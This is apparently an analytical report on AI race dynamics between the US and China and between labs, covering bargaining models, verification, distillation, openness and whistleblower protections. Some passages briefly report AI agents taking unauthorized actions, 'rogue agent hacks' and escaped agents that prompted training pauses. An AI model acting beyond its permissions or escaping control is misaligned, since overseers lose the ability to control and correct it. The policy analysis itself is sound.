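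A country that is ahead could also offer its rival something for staying out of the race. Stafford and Trager modelled two states that repeatedly choose whether to do AI research. A state loses 1 point in each round it does research. The research sometimes produces a useful discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery may be "transformative AI", which ends the race. After that, the winner gains points every round and the other state loses points.

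Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. If both keep to it, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and accidents are rarer because only one state is experimenting.

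In one example, a state that does research makes a discovery in 40 percent of rounds, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being transformative. The winner then gains 1 point per round and the other state loses 4. The deal works if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of overtaking. If the leader is three or more ahead, it expects to win anyway and won't share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

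Higher stakes can make a deal possible. If the loser of a race lost 1 point per round instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal however far behind it was, but the leader wouldn't offer it because it would have too little to fear from a race.

The benefits of everyday AI uses also affect whether states race. If these benefits are small, a state that is far enough behind stays out of the race, sometimes even without a deal. If they are very large, both states race however wide the gap. Ordinary AI products already earn American companies tens of billions of dollars a year, so a deal may be harder to reach than the example suggests.

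Paying the laggard in money can fail where sharing technology works. If the leader pays cash and keeps its discoveries to itself, its lead grows until the laggard can no longer threaten to race. The leader would then stop paying. The laggard expects this, so it refuses the deal at the start. When the leader shares technology, the laggard stays close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

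Stafford and Trager also considered whether a laggard might cheat by doing research in secret. It couldn't make much use of its discoveries without giving itself away, and an accident could expose it. They found that a deal could sometimes hold even if the leader couldn't see the laggard's research at all, for instance when transformative AI was probably a long way off. This finding is less encouraging if transformative AI is only a few years away, because a secret programme is then more likely to succeed.

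One real example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed countries could grow greatly within a decade. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The first American and Soviet draft of the treaty offered the other countries very little. Many objected, including some that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within ten years. The superpowers then added a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology.

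Emery-Xu and colleagues, who include Trager, use the same treaty as a case where countries were too far behind to race, but Stafford and Trager's account suggests that some of them were close enough to bargain. It is hard to say how much the bargain achieved. Some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

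The United States hasn't offered China a bargain like this on AI. It lets Nvidia sell China the H200, a second-tier AI chip, under licence, but as ordinary trade and not in return for restraint. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of them because it was trying to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This makes older technology a weak incentive for China.

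### Two governments answer the pacing essay

In his September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown. He also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He also said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (NDTV, *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*).

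Beijing objected for different reasons. The state-owned China Daily compared the proposal to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and said that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the American executives of fearmongering, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The state-backed Global Times, in *Targeting China’s AI*, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for first choking off China's technology and then offering to negotiate.

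The charge of exclusion is partly fair. Amodei did want talks with China, and Sinha describes four possible levels of agreement in the essay, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. But China would join only after the democracies had settled their own rules and the United States had tried to widen its lead. A Chinese official could reasonably see that as an attempt to win the race first.

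Chinese officials share some of Amodei's worries. On 14 September, the day of the China Daily editorial, an official standards body published an updated AI safety framework. It warned that AI was tending towards "recursive self-improvement", and that people might be unable to control its speed and direction. The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the editorial also called for cooperation on dangers that neither country could manage alone.

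Sinha argues that Amodei's plan describes Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard doesn't. He points out that in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of disaster, not when it has fewer chips. He is right about the laggard's choice, since in the earlier example, widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the C at which the laggard would pause from about 3.6 to 4.1.

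Export controls could still reduce the danger. At a gap of 0.2, a laggard that races alone wins 38 percent of the time, so the overall chance of disaster is about 6 percent. At a gap of 0.4, it wins 8 percent of the time, and the chance of disaster falls to about 1 percent. These figures assume that a laggard can't cause a disaster unless it wins, that the leader really does pause, and that controls widen the gap instead of speeding up China's own chip industry. Bessent's remarks about the H200 cast doubt on the last assumption.

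### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Formal talks under Trump began in September 2026, when Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York for what China's Commerce Ministry called the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade negotiations (央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

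Xi visited Washington a few days later, and the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their accounts match closely, except on terminology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*. The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, mentions no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. It adds that the two militaries want to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

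CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. An incident channel is a sensible place to start. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might think it was under attack. Washington would have a strong reason to explain quickly, and it could do so without revealing how the model worked.

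The channel has limits, though. Neither government's summary defines "incident". Warning a rival also reveals what a country's own models can do. And a government can pass on only what it knows, so Washington can't warn Beijing about an escaped agent that a company hasn't reported.

On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Sharing safety knowledge this way, without asking for restraint in return, would be easier to agree on than Stafford and Trager's bargain, but it would do less to slow a race.

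Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate. Some observers think divisions within the Trump administration are behind the latest restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The two-country models leave out divisions within a government. Beijing has to judge both what Trump intends and whether the rest of his government will follow him.

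Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. That would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear understanding. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement. Xinhua said only that Xi wanted the countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*.

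No one has said what counts as involvement, either. It could mean that a commander approves a whole operation or each separate strike, and Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Trump administration hasn't explained which it means. Both countries also have reasons to want fast, automated weapons. An Atlantic Council expert told VOA that China's military hoped to use AI to act faster than its adversaries, and the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

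Trump's position is unclear. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". After the summit he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

The US and Chinese governments set the second round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, again under the trade talks, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Tying AI to trade gives officials regular occasions to meet and more to bargain with, but a dispute over minerals or tariffs could then interrupt the safety talks.

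In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Britain and the United States then set up AI safety institutes, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 a group of governments agreed to form an international network of such institutes. China was not a founding member, so the network was better placed to help friendly governments compare test methods than to build trust between the United States and China. In 2025, the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the American institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

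### What a rival could check from outside

Governments that distrust each other have often banned only what they could detect. In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests because small ones were hard to tell from earthquakes, whereas other countries could detect a blast in the air from far away. Inspectors could have visited suspicious sites, but Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year and Moscow would accept no more than three.

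The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it didn't stop the arms race. The superpowers moved their tests underground and carried on for decades. A limit on the visible parts of AI development could have a similar result.

| Feature | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licensed exports and large factories | Smuggled chips, rented computing power and much of a rival's own production |
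| Data centres | Buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, from satellites | What the computers are doing |
| Training runs | Very little, unless the developer announces them | Their size, methods and safety tests |
| Rate of progress | What released models can do | Unreleased models, and how much AI is speeding up research |

Chips are probably the easiest to track, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. The United States will find this harder as China makes more of its own chips, since American export records won't include them. Large data centres are difficult to hide from satellites. Stafford and Trager argue that a country cheating on a large scale would also have to hire staff and acquire resources, which its rival would probably notice.

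It is much harder to tell what this equipment is being used for. Amodei took the SALT agreements of the 1970s as a model for an AI speed limit. Sinha objects that SALT limited missiles, which satellites could count, while a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Countries could limit computing power instead, but a developer that found a more efficient training method would advance faster without adding chips.

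Measuring the rate of progress requires internal data like the data Anthropic let METR see. A government would be far more reluctant to show such data to a rival's experts, because the experts could learn how to catch up or where to attack.

International inspectors might be more acceptable. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects civilian nuclear sites, but mainly in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, and an AI agreement would have to cover the two leading AI countries. START I is a better precedent, because the Americans and Soviets agreed to let each other's inspectors visit missile bases. Those inspectors counted weapons that both sides already understood, whereas AI inspectors might have to read the code and research plans that each country most wants to keep secret.

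The understanding on military AI would be even harder to verify, because a drone strike that a person approved looks the same from the outside as one that nobody approved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

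## What happens to researchers and open companies if secretive rivals get ahead?

A lab that publishes its methods or slows down for safety can't tell how much it is giving up if it can't see what a secretive developer is doing. Craw hoped in 2017 that well-behaved groups would keep up because there are more of them and they can share. But they may not keep up if secretive rivals can also read what they share.

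Suppose that two equally good labs each discover a useful training method every three months, and that a lab needs three months to copy a method the other has published. After a year, they have this many methods:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither publishes | 4 | 4 |
| Only A publishes | 4 | 7 |
| Both publish | 7 | 7 |

Publishing alone doesn't slow lab A down, since it has four methods either way. But customers compare the two labs' products, and lab B's are now better.

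Adding more open labs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three labs publish everything, while a fourth reads their work but publishes nothing. After a year, the three have 10 methods each and the fourth has 13. If the three share only with each other, they still have 10 each, but the fourth has 4. The gaps would be smaller among real labs, because they often discover the same things independently and copying takes skill.

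A lab loses ground when a rival copies it, and also when it slows down and a rival overtakes it. In both cases, customers may be the first to leave. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026, Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies were also trying not to slow down so much that customers defected to a more capable competitor.

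Revenue pays for computing power and staff. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek even after adjusting for purchasing power. The leading companies also tend to gain influence over standards, as with the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are designing.

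Secrecy may matter less than this suggests, because labs also need computing power. Epoch AI doubts that a lab with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power could make up the whole difference by combining clever methods, copying and distillation. If Epoch AI is right, a small open lab would probably fall behind even if it stopped sharing its discoveries.

### Which kinds of openness give a lead away?

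In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thinks openness about safety techniques and goals is plausibly good for both present and future generations, but that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the final stages of a race closer and therefore more dangerous.

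If everyone has the same algorithms, labs differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them are close to the leader. Suppose the leader builds a very powerful AI and needs six more months to make it controllable. It can do that work and still be first if it has a year's lead, but with only two months it has to choose between safety and winning. The same problem arises if safety precautions make an AI slower or less capable. The more labs are close behind, the more likely it is that at least one will skip the precautions.

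Bostrom also argues that general openness may speed up capabilities more than safety. Safety researchers already publish much of their work, so they would gain less from a new rule that everyone should publish.

There are also good arguments for openness. A closer race makes it harder for one company to monopolise the benefits of AI, which was one of the reasons Elon Musk gave for founding OpenAI. Openness can also help the lab itself. Rivals need time to copy a method, so its inventor keeps a short head start. Researchers like to work where they can publish, because their papers show other employers what they can do. An open lab may therefore attract better staff, even if it has no interest in the public good.

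When a rival is secretive, some kinds of openness put a lab at a greater disadvantage than others. A lab can publish a test for deception without giving away the model it tested. But the line between what is safe to share and what would help a rival isn't always clear, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report on the company's research speed showed.

### Distillation

A company that publishes nothing can still lose part of its lead by selling access to its model. Customers, including rivals, can distil the model by training another model on its answers, without knowing the company's methods.

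On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The companies they named include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to CyberScoop. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They said the companies had disguised their requests by sending them through several routes, and had saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

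China's Foreign Ministry called the US accusations about distillation unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength. The Commerce Ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that calling it an attack was a double standard. It threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

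These replies are not fully consistent. In an earlier statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that the practice was common in both countries. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reports that in private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

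Those documents leave little doubt that Chinese developers distil American models. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. People dispute how much difference distillation makes. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

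Anthropic published some numbers earlier in 2026, when it accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought DeepSeek's total was too small to matter much. He estimated that the other two had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (short pieces of text), enough to improve a model meaningfully in the later stages of training. But he didn't think distillation was crucial, because answers from a stronger model sometimes make the weaker one worse, and working out how to use them is a research problem.

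Distillation also can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own trial and error. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at Zyphra, an AI company that distils models, argues that distilled answers mostly prepare a model for this stage and that the big gains come later. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a lab reach similar broad capabilities with several times less computing power, which is a large saving but smaller than the leaders' tenfold advantage.

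Nobody outside the Chinese companies can compare their models with versions trained without answers from American models, so calling those answers the "main reason" or "one factor" is still a guess. The agencies used "core" to describe the companies' strategy, and a company can rely heavily on something that helps it only moderately.

A company that distils a rival's models can probably still get ahead of that rival, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. Interconnects gives the example of Anthropic's Sonnet, a smaller model that was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it so well from Opus. A follower could also copy the leader's abilities cheaply and spend the savings on new ideas.

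Distillation shows that rivals can copy a leader, but here the more secretive companies are mostly American. The American leaders keep their models' weights private, while many of the Chinese companies accused of copying them release theirs, so Western developers can learn from the Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes a Western lab that lawfully used Moonshot's Kimi to help develop its own model, Inkling, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using GPT or Claude in the same way.

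American companies disagree about what to do. In July 2026, 235 companies signed a letter organised by Microsoft that defended open-weight models and called distillation a widely used technique. Nvidia and Amazon signed it, and OpenAI joined later. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Anthropic didn't sign, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation while denying that it had ever wanted to ban open-weight models.

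Attempts to prevent copying can hurt researchers who aren't copying anything. Google used to show users its Gemini models' reasoning, and outside scientists built important early research on it. Google later hid the reasoning, probably because it feared distillation. Companies could also offer their best models only to selected customers. That would stop some rivals from copying the models, but it would also leave academics studying weaker ones.

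### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some companies have decided in advance what to do if a less careful rival catches up. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. The company said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI must first confirm that the rival's system has changed the risks, judge that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to them, and announce that it is adjusting its requirements. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's.

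In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. In version 3, from February 2026, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a significant lead over competitors and can't show that a model's risks are under control. It doesn't promise to keep waiting alone once it loses that lead.

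The case for making a company's safety commitments depend on what rivals do is clearest for misuse. If a rival's unprotected model already tells people how to make a weapon, refusing to answer the same question prevents little harm. The careful company would lose customers, and with them some of its ability to do safety research and influence the rules. Under pressure, the company might also break a promise to stop regardless of what rivals do, so an honest conditional promise could be worth more.

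The argument is much weaker for accidents. A terrorist needs only one helpful model, but every company's poorly controlled model can escape separately. If five companies each run a 2 percent risk of a disaster, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 10 percent, even though each company adds only a little to it.

The clauses also give the least careful company a lot of influence. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10, and every company has promised only to stay above the weakest. If the weakest company falls from 5 to 3, the rest can fall to just above 3. OpenAI's requirement that the change not increase overall risk should limit this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the change meets that requirement. Secretive rivals make this judgement harder, because OpenAI can't easily confirm what safeguards they have on systems they haven't released.

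Even a promise a company intends to keep may not be legally binding. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the company broke a promise that appeared only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the state might have to rely on a ban on misleading statements.

### How much is six weeks?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect its models better against theft and improve their alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that no particular incident prompted the decision and that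 Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The lead over Chinese companies may be smaller than that. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public.

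If Anthropic had a three-month lead and its rivals kept going at the same speed, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. A second delay of the same length would leave about a week. The six months of extra safety work in Bostrom's example would take longer than the entire lead. A closed American rival may also be closer than Moonshot, which would leave even less time for delays.

This comparison is rough, because a company that starts late can catch up before release. Raschka's figure also comes from benchmark scores, and Interconnects suggests that Chinese labs' approach to benchmarks makes them look slightly closer than they are. That might explain part of the difference from Amodei's estimate.

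If American officials are right that Chinese companies rely on distilling American models, a delay by American companies would also slow their Chinese rivals, who can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. People who believe that China depends on American models should therefore worry less about a delay than people who think China would catch up anyway.

techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and the company decides for itself when the safety work is finished. Anthropic had also told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month, and that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. It presented the delay as a risk before its shares went on sale, and as leadership afterwards.

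The earlier disclosure makes it more likely that the delay is real, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. METR's staff at Anthropic might also be able to check the dates. Anthropic has accepted a longer delay before, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later said the company had probably lost a large part of a lead of several months as a result.

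Investors didn't seem to mind the latest delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but they also joined a major stock index that day, which forces some funds to buy them. The delay could cost Anthropic much more if a competitor released a clearly better model in the meantime. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the summer pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions.

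### What researchers can do

A researcher who thinks their company is taking too many risks can stay and argue, organise with people at other companies, leave, or report the problem to someone outside. People often combine these.

Arguing inside a company is the hardest approach to assess, because successful arguments rarely become public. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, and its product teams paused development of new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Several embarrassing incidents contributed to these changes, and staff concerns may have too.

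When staff organise across companies, no single employer can dismiss the complaint as coming from a few unhappy employees. Some people in the industry thought the July statement on pacing led directly to the training pauses that Anthropic and OpenAI later disclosed, though the incidents were reason enough for both pauses.

Researchers who leave can speak more freely, but only if their contracts let them. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After the report, Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it wouldn't take their equity.

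A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism about risk, to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to allow open criticism that protects trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. They said ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

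The law has since improved. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person in the company, if the employee has good reason to think the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response. In the EU, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has an anonymous reporting tool.

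Whistleblower protections still have large gaps. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A product engineer who notices something alarming may not be protected, because the law covers only certain jobs. It also protects reports to officials and managers, but not posts on social media. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, federal law protects employees who report that the company has misled investors, but this doesn't cover reports of dangerous conduct that misled no one.

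### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Huamani (2026) reports that he thought neither Anthropic nor its competitors were acting responsibly.

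Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This made his warning more believable than an executive's, since critics often suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful. His post had over 115 million views by the next day.

His complaint was about a race between companies, so the new whistleblower laws would have helped him little. To be protected, he would have had to report a specific danger or a broken rule to an official instead of the public.

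Amodei published the first pacing essay four days after Coxon resigned. Alberto thought the resignation had brought AI safety into the mainstream and helped prepare the public for the essay. But the resignation probably didn't prompt the essay. Anthropic had already said on 1 September, a week before Coxon's post, that it would explain in the coming weeks how it planned to contribute to a coordinated slowdown.

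Before Coxon left, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had resigned in February, warning that the world was in peril from AI and other crises (NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026)). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by August, OpenAI had lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems, its chief futurist and another former leader of its safety teams. People leave jobs for many reasons, so these departures don't all count as protests.

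When researchers leave a company, everyone else is also worse off, because the company loses some of the people most likely to object to its next decision. Leaving doesn't always slow the AI race, either. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI partly over safety, then founded Anthropic, which became its main rival.

### Are researchers still hard to replace?

Avin argued in 2017 that skilled researchers were scarce enough to make demands about openness as well as pay. He also hoped that researchers who took responsibility for the future would hold their employers to good norms. Events at Google supported his view at first. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025.

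Staff can force a company to change course by threatening to leave, but the most dramatic case had little to do with openness. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought him back, and he returned within days. At the time, employees were also about to sell some of their shares at a high price.

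Avin was right about demand, at least for the best researchers. Epoch AI says the richest labs pay them exorbitant amounts and often poach them from each other. But the leading companies publish much less than they did in 2017, so researchers have mostly been better at negotiating for higher pay than for openness.

Secrecy itself may be one reason researchers stay quiet. If a company keeps their work secret, fewer outsiders know what they have done, so their threat to leave is weaker. Famous researchers have less to worry about, but unvested equity gives others another reason not to speak up.

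Automation could further weaken researchers' influence. Willison writes that Anthropic produces 80 percent of its code with its own coding agent. A company that can replace more of a researcher's work with AI loses less when that researcher quits. The smaller group of people who decide what the AI should work on may keep their influence for longer.

Amodei believes recruits still have considerable influence. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which competition for staff makes companies safer.

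The story is plausible, but he offers no figures and has an interest in believing it. thezvi likes the effect but worries that candidates may mention a practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits want. Hiring also can't explain every case in which companies copy each other. Altman promised to admit outside evaluators on the same day as Amodei, too soon for any candidate to have turned OpenAI down over it.

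The decline in publishing is harder to explain if Amodei is right. Researchers like to publish, so a lab that let them should have attracted the best candidates and forced its rivals to follow. Instead, the leading labs all became more secretive. Perhaps competition for recruits spreads a practice only if rivals lose little by adopting it, and a company gives up far more by publishing its training methods than by improving its safety tests. Amodei also admits that his strategy works better for the leading company. If the leader were secretive and could offer the most computing power and the highest pay, competition for recruits might make the industry more secretive.

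### Openness that can survive

The example of the four labs suggests that open companies could share only with those who share back. Programmers have done this for decades under the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to release its source code on the same terms. AI companies could avoid a similar condition because they mostly sell access to models on their own computers instead of distributing them. A stricter version of the licence covers software that people use over a network. But a licence protects only code, so a rival can still read about a method and write its own code for it.

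A club can exclude those who take information without sharing any. The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange jailbreaks and can stop sharing if a member contributes nothing. But universities and small developers that can't join also lose access. If members also shared training methods, they would increase their lead over everyone else and might face an antitrust case.

Labs can more freely share information that doesn't help a rival catch up. They can publish most safety tests, explain their goals and report accidents even if nobody else does. A company can also give away more valuable work if it earns its money from something else. Bostrom's example is a mining company that shares a new technique but still profits from using it on its own ore. Nvidia is in a similar position, because people who build on open models need the chips it sells.

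Companies stay open in this way only while they have a business reason to. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued in an essay that open models were the way forward. Epoch AI reports that by April 2026 Meta was allegedly planning to keep the weights of its next generation private, though it then said it would eventually offer open versions. Baidu, by contrast, released a model's weights after DeepSeek's success. Outside researchers who depend on such models can't be sure the next one will be open.

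Laws can protect openness that would otherwise put a company at a disadvantage. If every company has to publish a summary of its training data, none falls behind by doing it. The EU's rules apply to any developer that sells a general-purpose model there, including Chinese developers, so a company that moves abroad must still follow them unless it stays out of the European market. A secretive government project may never sell anything, in which case the rules wouldn't cover it. Outsiders would then probably learn about its work only if an insider told them, and many insiders would have no legal protection.
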